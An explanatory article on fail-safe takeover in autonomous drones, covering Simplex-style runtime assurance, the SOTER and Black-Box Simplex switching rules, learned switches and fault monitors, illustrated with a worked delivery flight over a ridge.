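# Fail-safe takeover in autonomous drones: detecting unsafe decisions and handing control to a fallback

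## What a drone decides in flight and why it needs a fallback

In a fail-safe takeover, an autonomous drone automatically transfers control from its main flight software to a simpler, trusted program when the main software is doing something unsafe or is about to. This is a form of *runtime assurance*, in which engineers keep an unproven system safe by monitoring it in operation and intervening, instead of proving it correct beforehand. Drones particularly need it because they have no pilot on board to take the controls and because more and more of their software is produced by machine learning.

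In an invented delivery flight, a multirotor, which has propellers and no wings, carries a parcel over a ridge from a depot in one valley to a village in the next while the wind is rising. Its full speed through the air is 15 m/s, it climbs at up to 4 m/s, and it brakes at 5 m/s². In still air it needs 3 seconds and 22.5 m to stop from full speed (15² / (2 × 5)). At full speed and full climb it gains 4 m for every 15 m it covers, so a hillside steeper than about 15 degrees rises faster than the drone does. A tail wind of 5 m/s increases its ground speed to 20 m/s and reduces the steepest slope it can outclimb to about 11 degrees.

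### The layers of decision logic

The *decision logic* is the software that chooses where the drone goes and how. On the ridge flight it has four layers. Mission choice determines whether to fly in this wind, and whether to continue or turn back when the battery drains too fast. Route planning picks a series of waypoints, perhaps through a saddle in the ridge or over the top. Path following compares the drone's position with the line between two waypoints and calculates the tilt and thrust needed to return to it. Motor control converts tilt and thrust into a command for each motor. All four layers depend on the *state estimate*, which is the drone's calculated position, speed and attitude (its tilt and heading). If the estimate puts the drone 30 m too high, the drone can hit the ridge even if the planner works perfectly.

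Real software follows this division fairly closely. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, a navigator handles autonomous flight, a position controller converts a desired position into attitude and thrust, a mixer converts forces into individual motor commands, and an estimator combines the sensor readings. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) describe much the same stack for a drone that patrols a city in their paper on *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. The layers run at very different speeds. Most of PX4's inertial sensor drivers sample 1,000 times a second and publish 250 times a second, while the navigator runs considerably slower. At 15 m/s, the ridge drone moves 6 cm between inertial messages and 15 m while a planner computes for one second.

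Learned components, which are trained on data or simulated flights instead of following rules written by an engineer, have now reached every layer, though most of the examples are research systems. At the top layer, *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs in which a language model reads an operator's request, breaks it into tasks and picks a solver for each, but notes that specialised modules must still guarantee physical feasibility. For example, a language model might turn "get this over before the storm" into a job with a deadline, but another module must check that the battery and the wind allow it. For route planning, researchers use models that take in both images and text. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also covers models that turn camera images and instructions directly into flight commands, which merges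 several layers into one. Running such large models on a drone's own computer is still difficult.

At the lower levels of control, the networks are small and fast. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a learned policy in the outer control loop, which follows the path, and reports that the team's earlier learned controller tracked better than a classical one in nominal flight conditions. PX4 now includes two neural-network modules for multirotors, both marked as experimental on its *Neural Network Control* page. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) built the first, described in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*. It takes in 15 numbers (position error, attitude, velocity and rotation rate) and outputs four motor forces. According to PX4's *Neural Networks* page, it replaces the entire controller structure. The second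 comes from *RAPTOR* (2025), whose 2,084-parameter policy flew ten different real quadrotors, from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining.

Drone racing best shows how good these controllers are and how far they are from dependable. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. One neural network, with three layers of 64 neurons each, sent motor commands 500 times a second, and another picked out the racing gates in the camera image to help estimate the drone's state. The most reliable control network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). The team attributes most of the mishaps to development work or hardware, and racing encourages risk, but a parcel service could not accept losing about one flight in nine.

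The state estimate may be the most delicate place for a learned component, because its errors affect every layer. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen, 2026) studies networks that predict how far a drone has moved in the last half second from its thrust and rotation, without a camera or satellite navigation. A filter then combines the prediction with the inertial readings. An earlier method of this kind had an average position error of 0.93 m on flight patterns from its training, but an error of 17.7 m on one new pattern, shaped like an ampersand. The paper's version cut the average error on unfamiliar patterns by 28% but did worse on the familiar ones.

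### Four reasons to take control away

The simplest reason for a takeover is a software or hardware fault. If the ridge drone's route planner misreads the crest's height in metres as feet, it places the crest at less than a third of its true height and plots a course into the hillside. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) surveys threats that include software bugs, component failures, lost network connections and empty batteries.

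Software can also work exactly as built but have a badly specified goal. Desai and colleagues flew a drone repeatedly round four points under PX4's own low-level controller, which optimises for time. The drone overshot in fast manoeuvres, and some of its trajectories ran into obstacles. Desai and colleagues partly blame the approximate model of the drone inside such controllers, but the main problem is an objective that rewards speed and gives no weight to clearance. On the delivery flight, a planner that minimises delivery time would fly too close to the crest for the same reason.

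Software can also meet conditions it was not built for. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, showed this on an aircraft taxiing on the ground, not a drone in flight. A neural network steered the aircraft by estimating the position of the centreline from camera images. To provoke unsafe behaviour, Cofer used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. With monitors in place, the system intervened. The code had no bug and the goal was right, but the light differed from that in the training images. The ampersand flight is an example of the same problem in a state estimate.

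The last reason is deliberate interference. Someone on the ridge with a transmitter could broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, which would shift the drone's estimate of its position sideways even though every program on board was working correctly.

A monitor measures effects, so it may be unable to tell these four causes apart. A drone sinking towards the slope looks much the same whether a motor is weakening, the air is descending or the height reading is false. The cause still matters when choosing a fallback, since a backup that relies on satellite navigation helps after a planning bug but not against the transmitter.

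Whether a hazard is deliberate also affects how engineers argue that the drone is safe. *Adverse* conditions are natural hazards such as wind and ice, while *adversarial* conditions come from somebody who intends harm. A designer can use statistics on gusts over a ridge to estimate how often they exceed what the drone can handle. An attacker can wait for the worst moment, watch how the drone reacts and try again, so a record of past flights is weak evidence that the drone will withstand an attack. Research tends to treat the two kinds of condition separately, and Zhang and colleagues leave malicious attackers out of their survey because they consider them a security topic. Some physical effects can belong to either kind. For example, radio interference, which was blamed when almost 90 drones from a light show fell into the harbour at Sydney, may be an accident or an attack.

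### Why a drone cannot simply stop

A car whose software fails can brake and stay where it stops without further control, though it may block a lane. The roboticists Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts point out in ScienceAlert that an aircraft cannot pull over. The drone itself therefore has to recognise the emergency, find a place to land and get there, perhaps with some of its systems no longer working.

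A multirotor can at least stop in the air, but hovering still requires battery charge, working motors, a usable state estimate and a controller that corrects the tilt many times a second. Switching everything off is worse, because a drone falling from 50 m hits the ground after 3.2 seconds at about 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Switching off is one form of *flight termination*, which means deliberately ending the flight at once by cutting the motors or opening a parachute. It may be the least bad choice over an empty hillside, but almost never over a village street.

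Engineers distinguish *fail-safe* systems from *fail-operational* ones. After a failure, a fail-safe drone reaches a state of low harm, such as a landing in a clear field, while a fail-operational drone keeps flying safely and may even complete its delivery. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) define fail-safe more strictly, as failing safely and causing no damage when something in the system breaks. They prescribe a separate safety controller for physical systems that lack this property, as a drone in the air does. In practice, even a drone designed only to land after a failure must be fail-operational for the minute or so that the landing takes.

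### Three parts, and where the idea came from

The arrangement has three parts. The *primary controller* is the capable but unproven software that normally flies the drone. The *fallback controller* is the simpler, trusted software that flies after a takeover. The *monitor* checks during flight whether a safety condition holds, and triggers the takeover if the condition fails or is about to fail. Desai and colleagues call the two controllers the advanced controller and the safe controller, and their "decision module" does both the checking and the switching. Timing the switch is the hardest part of the design, because the fallback must take over while it can still save the drone.

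The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the early 1990s. A July 1995 overview by Sha and colleagues traces the work to papers from 1992 and 1993. They were concerned with industrial and defence computing in general. Factories were running outdated software because nobody dared to change it, and the usual safeguard of running identical software on several computers and taking the majority's output did not help. This protects against a broken computer, but all the copies share any design mistake. It also makes the software hard to improve. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the vote discards the upgrade, and if they upgrade the majority, a single new bug brings the system down.

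Sha and colleagues proposed backups that differ from the main program and can give different outputs, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. They compared such a backup to an airliner's oxygen masks, which keep passengers alive without restoring cabin pressure. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members put bugs into the running control program. They reported that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

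Later accounts often begin with Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", as does that of Crenshaw (2008), his doctoral student. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explained the principle with a sorting problem. There are two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first and can rearrange the list, but it cannot add, delete or alter items. When it finishes, a single pass through the list checks the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program contains, and it usually arrives quickly.

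Nobody can tell at a glance whether a motor command is correct, as they could with a sorted list. A monitor can check whether the command leads to a state that the simple controller can still handle, and if it does, Sha would accept the command without proof that it is correct. He found the same principle in a crewed aircraft, the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second counts as simple because engineers had more than 25 years of experience with it. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the limits of the second.

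This approach relies on the fallback being easier to check than the main flight software. Sha measures a program's logical complexity by the number of states that someone has to check, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten independent yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. A fallback that can only brake, climb and land may be small enough to verify in full. Learned software is also hard to check for a reason that has little to do with its size. Under DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, developers must provide evidence that a program does what its requirements demand and nothing else. One way to get that evidence is to look for code that no requirement-based test has exercised. Cofer objects that this method doesn't work for a learned component, because nothing in it traces back to a requirement. RAPTOR's 2,084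 parameters would fit on a few printed pages, but an inspector who read them would learn almost nothing about what the drone will do in a gust.

Cofer also asked whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the component they guard. They can for a rule like "stay above this height", but a monitor for "land where nobody is standing" may itself need a camera and a learned network to find the people, which would remove much of the scheme's advantage.

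## When control must pass to the fallback, and when it may return

A monitor that waits until the drone has broken a safety limit acts too late, because the drone has momentum. If the ridge drone flies toward a rock face at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop (10² / (2 × 5)). At 9 m from the rock, braking can no longer prevent the crash.

### Recoverable states

The *safe set* is the set of states that the drone must never leave, where a state includes position, speed, battery charge and anything else that affects safety. A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback controller can still keep the drone in the safe set. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives a simple example, a ground rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. If the rover moves at speed v and decelerates at a rate a, its state is recoverable when the stopping distance, v² / (2a), is less than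 the distance to the nearest obstacle. A fallback that could also swerve would have more recoverable states, because it could avoid some obstacles that are too close for the rover to stop in time.

For a drone that tilts, drifts and climbs, the monitor needs *reachability analysis*, which calculates all the states the drone could reach within a given time. These states form a curved region in many dimensions that is usually impractical to calculate exactly, so engineers enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain it. If the box is too large, the monitor takes control away unnecessarily, but if it is too small, the monitor could miss a crash.

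Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* why the boxes tend to grow. Each step of the calculation draws a box around a curved set, and the next step starts from the whole box, so the extra space accumulates. Tighter methods usually take too long to run in flight, so engineers mostly run them beforehand.

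A rough box around the reachable set can be calculated fast enough for a small drone. Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, split the equations of motion into parts that increase and parts that decrease with each variable. A single simulation can then track the lowest and highest corners of the box, however many disturbances might act on the drone. They tested the method on two quadrotors, each moving in a vertical plane, with eight state variables between them. A small onboard computer calculated the reachable set in under 5 milliseconds, and the controller updated 100 times a second.

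### The switching rule in SOTER

Desai and colleagues built reachability into the switching rule of SOTER. Both controllers run all the time, and a decision module lets the commands of only one of them through. Every Δ seconds, the module reads the drone's state and applies this rule:

- If the primary is flying and any possible commands could take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ, the fallback takes over.
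- If the fallback is flying and the drone is inside a smaller, "safer" set, control returns to the primary.
- In all other cases, the controller that is flying keeps control.

"Any possible commands" includes commands that the primary would never give. Engineers design the module as if the primary might send the worst possible command at any moment, so they only need to know the full range of commands the primary can send, not how it works. Each protected module starts with the fallback in control, and the primary takes over once the drone is in the safer set.

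The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- **Timing.** The decision module runs every Δ seconds, and both controllers run at least that often and produce the same kinds of output.
- **Holding.** From any state in the safe set, the fallback can keep the drone in the safe set forever.
- **Recovery.** From any state in the safe set, the fallback brings the drone into the safer set in a finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.
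- **Depth.** From any state in the safer set, no commands can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ.

To meet the holding condition, the safe set must contain only recoverable states. A drone 9 m from the rock and closing at 10 m/s is still outside the rock but certain to hit it, so the set must exclude that state. If the fallback only brakes, the drone's distance from the rock must be at least v² / (2a). Before the drone flies, engineers must find this set and prove that the fallback keeps the drone in it. Desai and colleagues used an existing tool, FaSTrack, to construct a fallback for their drone, and another existing tool to calculate the region from which the drone could hit an obstacle within 2Δ.

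From these conditions, Desai and colleagues prove safety in a short argument written by hand and not machine-checked. While the fallback is flying, the holding condition keeps the drone safe. While the primary is flying, the proof shows that the drone always has at least Δ seconds before it could leave the safe set, whatever the primary does. If the decision module leaves the primary in control at a check, no commands can take the drone out of the safe set for 2Δ seconds. By the next check Δ seconds have passed, so at least Δ seconds remain. If the module orders a takeover then, the fallback runs at least once in the remaining time and then holds the drone in the safe set. When control returns to the primary, the depth condition again provides 2Δ seconds. The drone therefore stays safe in each interval between checks, and so throughout the flight.

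The proof also shows why the module looks 2Δ ahead rather than Δ. The drone may wait up to Δ for the next check, and then up to another Δ for the fallback's first command.

### Why a slow monitor makes a timid drone

Suppose the drone is flying at 10 m/s towards a wall, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and has a decision module that runs every 0.1 seconds. The module must look 0.2 seconds ahead. In the worst case, the primary accelerates throughout, so the drone covers 2.1 m and reaches 11 m/s. It then needs 12.1 m to stop (11² / (2 × 5)). The takeover must come 14.2 m from the wall, although braking from 10 m/s takes only 10 m.

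The worst case uses all of that margin. If the module checks just before the drone comes within 14.2 m of the wall, it leaves the primary in control. The primary may then accelerate for 0.1 seconds until the next check and for another 0.1 seconds until the fallback's first command. The drone is then 12.1 m from the wall and moving at 11 m/s, which leaves exactly enough room to stop.

The takeover distance grows quickly if the checks are less frequent:

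| Time between checks (Δ) | Distance flown in 2Δ | Speed after 2Δ | Distance to stop | Takeover distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.1 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 14.2 m |
| 0.15 s | 3.2 m | 11.5 m/s | 13.2 m | 16.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 35 m |

In general, the takeover distance is v² / (2a) + 4vΔ + 4aΔ². The first term is the stopping distance, and the other two are the price of the delay. With checks every half second, this price is 25 m. A slow monitor therefore makes a timid drone, which gives up control far from any danger. On the ridge, it would rule out flying fast towards any slope closer than 35 m, even if the primary always turned away in time. (The 0.15 seconds in the table comes from a sample program by Desai and colleagues, in which the primary runs every 10 milliseconds and the fallback every 60.)

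*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) showed the same effect in a simulation of a drone exploring a walled square. The planner had no information about the walls, and the decision module looked ahead by a number of waypoints rather than seconds. The drone kept further from the walls when the module looked two waypoints ahead instead of one.

Engineers can reduce this conservatism by checking as often as the computer can manage, and by making less pessimistic assumptions about the primary. Desai and colleagues point out that the module could consider only the commands the primary would actually give, but it would then depend on knowing how the primary behaves.

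A vehicle can also carry several fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues let the primary keep control as long as at least one fallback could recover from the state that the primary's next command would lead to. They tried this on a wheeled pavement-delivery robot, using two differently tuned versions of a simple path-following controller as fallbacks. Before the robot drives, their software calculates which states each version can recover from, separately for different ranges of path curvature. While it drives, the decision module only has to combine the results for the curvature ahead. This took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A drone might carry one fallback that brakes and another that climbs, with separate results for different winds, but Jäger and colleagues did not test their method on an aircraft.

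### Returning control without rapid switching

Many earlier designs specified only when the fallback takes over. Desai and colleagues also wanted a safe way to return control from the fallback, because a drone that stays with its fallback after every brief hazard will be slow or may never deliver its parcel.

Returning control as soon as the reason for the takeover has gone can make the drone switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. Suppose the fallback takes over 14.2 m from the wall and immediately starts to brake. At the next check, 0.1 seconds later, the drone is 13.2 m from the wall and has slowed to 9.5 m/s. The takeover distance at that speed is only 13.0 m, so the primary would regain control. If the primary is still steering toward the wall, it would speed up to 10 m/s, and the fallback would take over again at the following check. This switching, which engineers call *chattering*,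 makes the drone jerk, wears out the motors, and gives neither controller enough time to do its job.

A gap between the two sets prevents this. Suppose control returns only if no commands could take the drone out of the safe set within 0.4 seconds, while the takeover rule still looks 0.2 seconds ahead. The fallback then keeps braking until the drone has slowed to about 4.3 m/s, 6 m from the wall. After that, the primary keeps control for at least 0.3 seconds, even if it immediately accelerates toward the wall. A larger gap would let it keep control for longer.

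The depth condition requires only a small gap and guarantees that the primary keeps control for at least Δ, one interval between checks. In their obstacle experiments, Desai and colleagues chose the largest safer set the condition allows. They acknowledge that a large safer set increases the use of the primary but makes repeated switching more likely, and they leave the choice to the programmer.

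The recovery condition prevents the fallback from keeping control indefinitely. A fallback that only brakes could leave the drone hovering a few centimetres from the wall until the battery ran out. To satisfy the condition, the fallback must also move the drone away from the wall. In the simulation by Shivakumar and colleagues, it flies the drone back to the middle of the square.

The return rule can be less rigorous than the takeover rule because, as long as the takeover rule works, a mistake in the return rule can cause chattering but not a crash. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) therefore uses a rule of thumb that returns control when the safety margin is large enough to last for m time steps at its current rate of change and the system will stay within its operating limits for that long. For example, if the margin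 is changing by 2 meters per second, the time step is 0.1 seconds and m is 20, the margin must be at least 4 meters. The paper also describes a stricter version, which guarantees no new takeover for m steps but could leave the fallback in control for longer than desired.

Waiting for a fixed time also prevents chattering, but it can leave a vehicle under its slower fallback controller for a long time. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a wheeled robot had to stay with its fallback for 12.45 seconds after each takeover, so ten takeovers would add up to more than two minutes. Instead of using a timer, Jäger and colleagues calculate a single number from the robot's distance from its path and its error in heading, and return control when this number falls well below the limit within which they have proved the fallback stable.

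Even without chattering, the drone may fly safely but never deliver its parcel. On the ridge, the primary might fly at the crest, the fallback might bring the drone back, and the two might repeat this until the battery is low. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) addresses this problem in heavy ground robots. Its method tracks how much of the task remains and treats any progress lost through the learned controller's actions as a debt that must be repaid. If the debt is repaid and each controller's turn ends in a finite time, the robot switches only finitely many times and reaches its goal.

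### The battery rule

The same switching rule can protect a drone from running out of charge. In SOTER's battery module, the primary passes the planned route to the flight controls, and the fallback lands the drone from wherever it is. The fallback takes over when the current charge, minus the most that the drone could use in 2Δ, is less than the charge needed to land. Desai and colleagues calculate the landing charge for the greatest height that the drone reaches, which is more than most landings need but can be worked out before the flight. Charge falls slowly compared with how fast the drone moves, so the module can check it less often than the drone checks for obstacles.

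Suppose the ridge drone needs 12% of a full charge to land from the greatest height and can use at most 1% in 2Δ. The fallback then takes over when less than 13% is left. Control returns only above 85%, which in practice means after somebody has recharged the battery, and this large gap prevents rapid switching back and forth between the two controllers.

Desai and colleagues define the safe set here as any charge above zero. Taken literally, this definition breaks the holding condition, because a drone at 100 m with almost no charge left is in the set but cannot land. The takeover rule corrects for this by reserving the charge needed to land, so the set that the fallback actually holds is every state with at least that much charge. The rule also assumes that the drone can land below its current position, which may not be true over a steep or wooded ridge.

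A drone with several of these modules needs a rule for when more than one triggers a takeover. Desai and colleagues prove that modules keep their separate guarantees when they work together, as long as they control different outputs, but say the theory does not yet cover cases in which a takeover in one module requires a takeover in another. Shivakumar and colleagues used two simulated wheeled robots that had separate monitors for collisions, for battery charge and for a *geofence*, a software boundary that the robot must not cross. Each monitor had its own fallback, but a robot can follow only one at a time, so the programmers ranked them by hand, with collisions first, the geofence second and the battery last. This order might not suit a drone, which falls when its battery is empty.

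### What happened in the SOTER experiments

Desai and colleagues first measured how much the protection slowed the drone. With the primary controller alone, the drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly through four points, but it could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with both controllers and the switching rule, which preserved most of the primary's speed advantage.

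They also planted bugs in the route planner that made some of its routes run through obstacles, and they put the planner in its own protected module. The complete system therefore had three modules, one each for the route, the flight along it and the battery.

The largest test simulated a drone flying between random points in a city for 104 hours and about 1,505 km, using the real PX4 autopilot software. The fallback took over 109 times and avoided a potential failure, and the primary was in control for more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Desai and colleagues do not say whether the 34 crashes are among the 109 takeovers, so these figures do not give a success rate. They also report no matching run without protection, so the total number of crashes the system prevented is unknown.

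In each of the crashes, the decision module ordered the takeover as the proof required, but the computer did not run the fallback in time to save the drone. This violated the proof's timing condition, which assumes that the fallback runs at least once every Δ seconds. The test used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which can delay one program while it runs another. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to run programs by fixed deadlines, would prevent these crashes, but they left this for future work.

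The experiments also left out several difficulties of a real delivery. The obstacles were fixed and on the map, there was no wind, and the designers assumed the state estimate was accurate within known limits. The reachability calculation can include wind as a disturbance, which moves the takeover point farther from the obstacle. The proof does not cover state estimate errors larger than the assumed limits.

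### Checking a stored plan in flight

SOTER needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe before the flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its fallback can be any unverified program, such as a neural network, and can even be wrong. The system stays safe because the decision module always stores a recovery plan that it has already checked.

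At each time step, the primary proposes one command. The fallback writes a plan that begins with this command and continues with a recovery, such as braking and landing. The decision module simulates the plan from the current state. If the plan is *permanently safe*, meaning the drone stays safe throughout and can then safely repeat the last command forever, the module stores the plan and executes its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and executes the next command from the previously stored plan.

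The safety proof is even simpler than SOTER's. If the drone starts with a permanently safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another such plan, the drone always has one. A module that rejected every new plan would be safe, but the drone would never do anything useful. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. The primary keeps full control if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

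Since the module checks the actual command instead of the worst possible one, it can wait longer before it intervenes. In the wall example with steps of 0.1 seconds, a primary that holds the speed at 10 m/s can stay in control until the drone is 11 m from the wall. The drone covers 1 m during the next step and then has the 10 m it needs to stop. If the primary commanded maximum acceleration, the module would intervene at about 12 m. SOTER has to take over at 14.2 m in both cases.

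Control returns as soon as a new plan passes the check. Mehmood and colleagues do not require a gap between the conditions for switching to the fallback and back, or a waiting time, so the basic rule does not prevent chattering (rapid switching between the two controllers).

Black-Box Simplex was tested only in simulation, and not on drones. In one test, 12 robots on a flat surface crossed a circle at the same time. The module rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and all the robots reached their targets, coming no closer to each other than 1.724 units against a required minimum of 1.7. The other test used a detailed model of the F-16, a crewed fighter jet, with a fallback made of neural networks designed to prevent collisions between pairs of aircraft. When three jets flew towards each other under these networks alone, two passed within 175 ft (53 m). With Black-Box Simplex, the closest pass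 was 1,602 ft (488 m), just over the required 1,500 ft. Fifteen jets also crossed safely, with a minimum distance of 1,500.5 ft. In a test with four jets, the networks alone kept them 5,342 ft apart, while Black-Box Simplex allowed them to come within 1,600 ft because it interfered less with their planned routes.

With margins this narrow, the method interferes little but relies heavily on an accurate model. If the real jets had turned slightly more slowly than the simulated ones, they would have broken the limit. Engineers can allow for such errors by checking a range of possible states, which took only about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. But the range grows over time because the stored plan is a fixed list of commands that does not correct for gusts or measurement errors. On the ridge, a plan to brake for three seconds might be safe in calm air but impossible to approve in gusty wind.

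*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) describes a related method for aircraft. Its plan follows the normal route up to a chosen time and then switches to a backup controller, which can respond to what the aircraft is doing instead of following fixed commands. But engineers must again prove in advance that the backup controller can keep the aircraft within a particular safe region once it gets there.

Checking plans also takes computing time. Mehmood and colleagues could simulate one jet about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. If the laptop simulated fifteen jets one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between commands, while the jets were almost a minute from the centre of the circle. If a check finishes late, the module continues with the stored plan, so the delay is not dangerous in itself. The method is therefore less sensitive than SOTER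 to the kind of delay behind the 34 crashes, but the small program that sends the stored commands still has to run on time.

### Learning when to switch

Both SOTER and Black-Box Simplex need a model of how the drone moves. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the switch by trial and error in a simulator. Their six-rotor drone had to stay within a box-shaped geofence in random winds. The fallback stopped the rotors and opened a parachute, and the primary never got control back after that.

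The training penalised the switch by 1 if the drone left the geofence and by a smaller amount, α, if the switch opened the parachute. The size of α sets the balance between *false takeovers*, where the primary was safe, and *missed takeovers*, where the switch acts too late or not at all. The switch should open the parachute roughly when the chance of leaving the geofence is greater than α. With α at 0.1, preventing one escape justifies about nine false takeovers.

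Lazarus and colleagues kept the switch simple. The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the switch used only distance to the geofence and speed in three directions, wind in two directions, and whether the parachute was already open. It multiplied each input by a learned weight and added the results to compare the value of continuing with the value of opening the parachute. The team chose this design over a deep neural network because an inspector can read the weights. However, a weighted sum cannot exactly match even the basic braking rule, in which stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

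Training the switch was difficult because reinforcement learning normally tries random actions, and one random action could end the flight. If the switch had a 1% chance of opening the parachute at random at each step, fewer than one flight in a hundred would last 500 steps, so training would include hardly any successful deliveries. In the first attempts, the switch opened the parachute on every flight. The team solved this by first training the switch on flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the geofence.

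Without protection, the drone left the geofence on about a quarter of flights. Across a range of settings for both methods, the learned switch was better than the fixed-distance rule at balancing staying inside against avoiding unnecessary parachute landings. This is plausible, since the fixed rule treats all drones 5 m from the boundary the same, even though one flying away from the boundary is in much less danger than one that the wind is pushing outwards.

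The learned switch needs neither a proven safe set nor a reachability calculation in flight, and it can take account of wind and speed in ways an engineer might not think of. But it has no proof of safety, and its training and tests used one short route and one pattern of winds. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule anew for each system. Training could replace some of that work, but a switch trained over flat ground would not have encountered the air currents over a ridge. Using a parachute as the fallback also makes the decision easier to learn than it would be for most drones, because the switch never has to determine when to return control to the primary. Lazarus and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

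## Detecting unsafe behaviour in flight

The switching rules above decide when the fallback must act, but a monitor first has to detect the danger from sensor readings and commands. The monitor's method determines which faults it can catch. Drones use four main kinds of monitor, which check fixed limits, compare the drone's motion with a prediction, look for unfamiliar input to a learned component, or look for signs of instability.

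### Fixed limits

The simplest monitor compares a sensor reading or part of the state estimate with a limit set before the flight, and outputs yes or no. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* page lists limits on height, distance from home, flight time, battery charge and estimated position error.

A badly chosen limit can block a manoeuvre the drone needs. A multirotor brakes by tilting backwards, and the ridge drone must tilt about 27 degrees to slow down at 5 m/s². A limit of 25 degrees would trigger a takeover every time the drone braked that hard, while a limit of 80 degrees would not trigger one until the drone was almost on its side.

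A limit on position also has to allow for momentum. PX4's standard geofence triggers a response only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds a second boundary inside the first. The drone can stop and hover at the inner boundary, and terminate the flight only if it still crosses the outer one. PX4 recommends a gap of at least the stopping distance, v² / (2a), with extra room for tail winds and position errors. The ridge drone needs 22.5 m in still air, but a tail wind of 5 m/s raises this to 40 m (20² / (2 × 5)). The software does not check that the operator has left enough room.

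A missing input can silently disable a safety check. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to return, including the climb, descent and landing. If PX4 measures the battery itself, the operator has to enter the battery's capacity for this calculation. Otherwise, the check never triggers and PX4 gives no warning. The drone then has only the cruder limit on battery percentage, which ignores the distance home.

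Fixed limits miss any fault that keeps the readings within range, including a fault in the readings themselves. If the state estimate puts the ridge drone 30 m too high, a minimum-height check will pass while the drone flies into the crest. PX4 rejects a hovering drone's position estimate if the estimated error grows too large, or if no sensor has measured speed or position for too long. But the software calculates that error from the same sensors, so a wrong position can come with a small estimated error. False satellite signals can get past the check in the same way.

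### Comparing motion with a prediction

Another kind of monitor uses a model to predict the drone's motion from the commands and the state estimate, then subtracts the prediction from the actual motion. It raises an alarm when the difference, called the *residual*, exceeds a threshold. Version 1.18 of PX4 added a simple check of this kind for multirotors and other rotary-wing drones, using the commanded height as the prediction. If the drone sinks more than a set distance below that height, the software terminates the flight and can open a parachute.

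On the ridge flight, a residual could show that the drone's braking is weaker than the figure used in the takeover rule. The model predicts that a drone braking from 15 m/s at 5 m/s² will slow to 14.5 m/s after 0.1 seconds. If a worn motor allows only 4 m/s², the speed is 14.6 m/s and the residual is 0.1 m/s. Although this residual is small, the drone now needs 28 m to stop instead of 22.5 m, so every takeover distance based on braking at 5 m/s² is too short.

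The difficulty is noise in the speed estimate. The table assumes that this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s and that the monitor checks ten times a second. The last two columns give the loss of braking that produces a residual equal to the threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Braking loss, predicting 0.1 s ahead | Braking loss, predicting 0.5 s ahead |
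|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m/s | 97 | 1.5 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| 0.20 m/s | 2.3 | 2.0 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.02 | 2.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |

A higher threshold removes false alarms but lets larger faults go undetected. Predicting further ahead reveals smaller faults, because the lost braking accumulates, but the drone flies about 7 m in the half second before the monitor produces a result. Predictions also become less accurate further ahead, so the real gain is smaller than the one in the table. Wind makes the threshold harder to choose, because a gust from behind reduces braking just as a weak motor does. A threshold high enough to ignore ordinary gusts will also miss faults of the same size.

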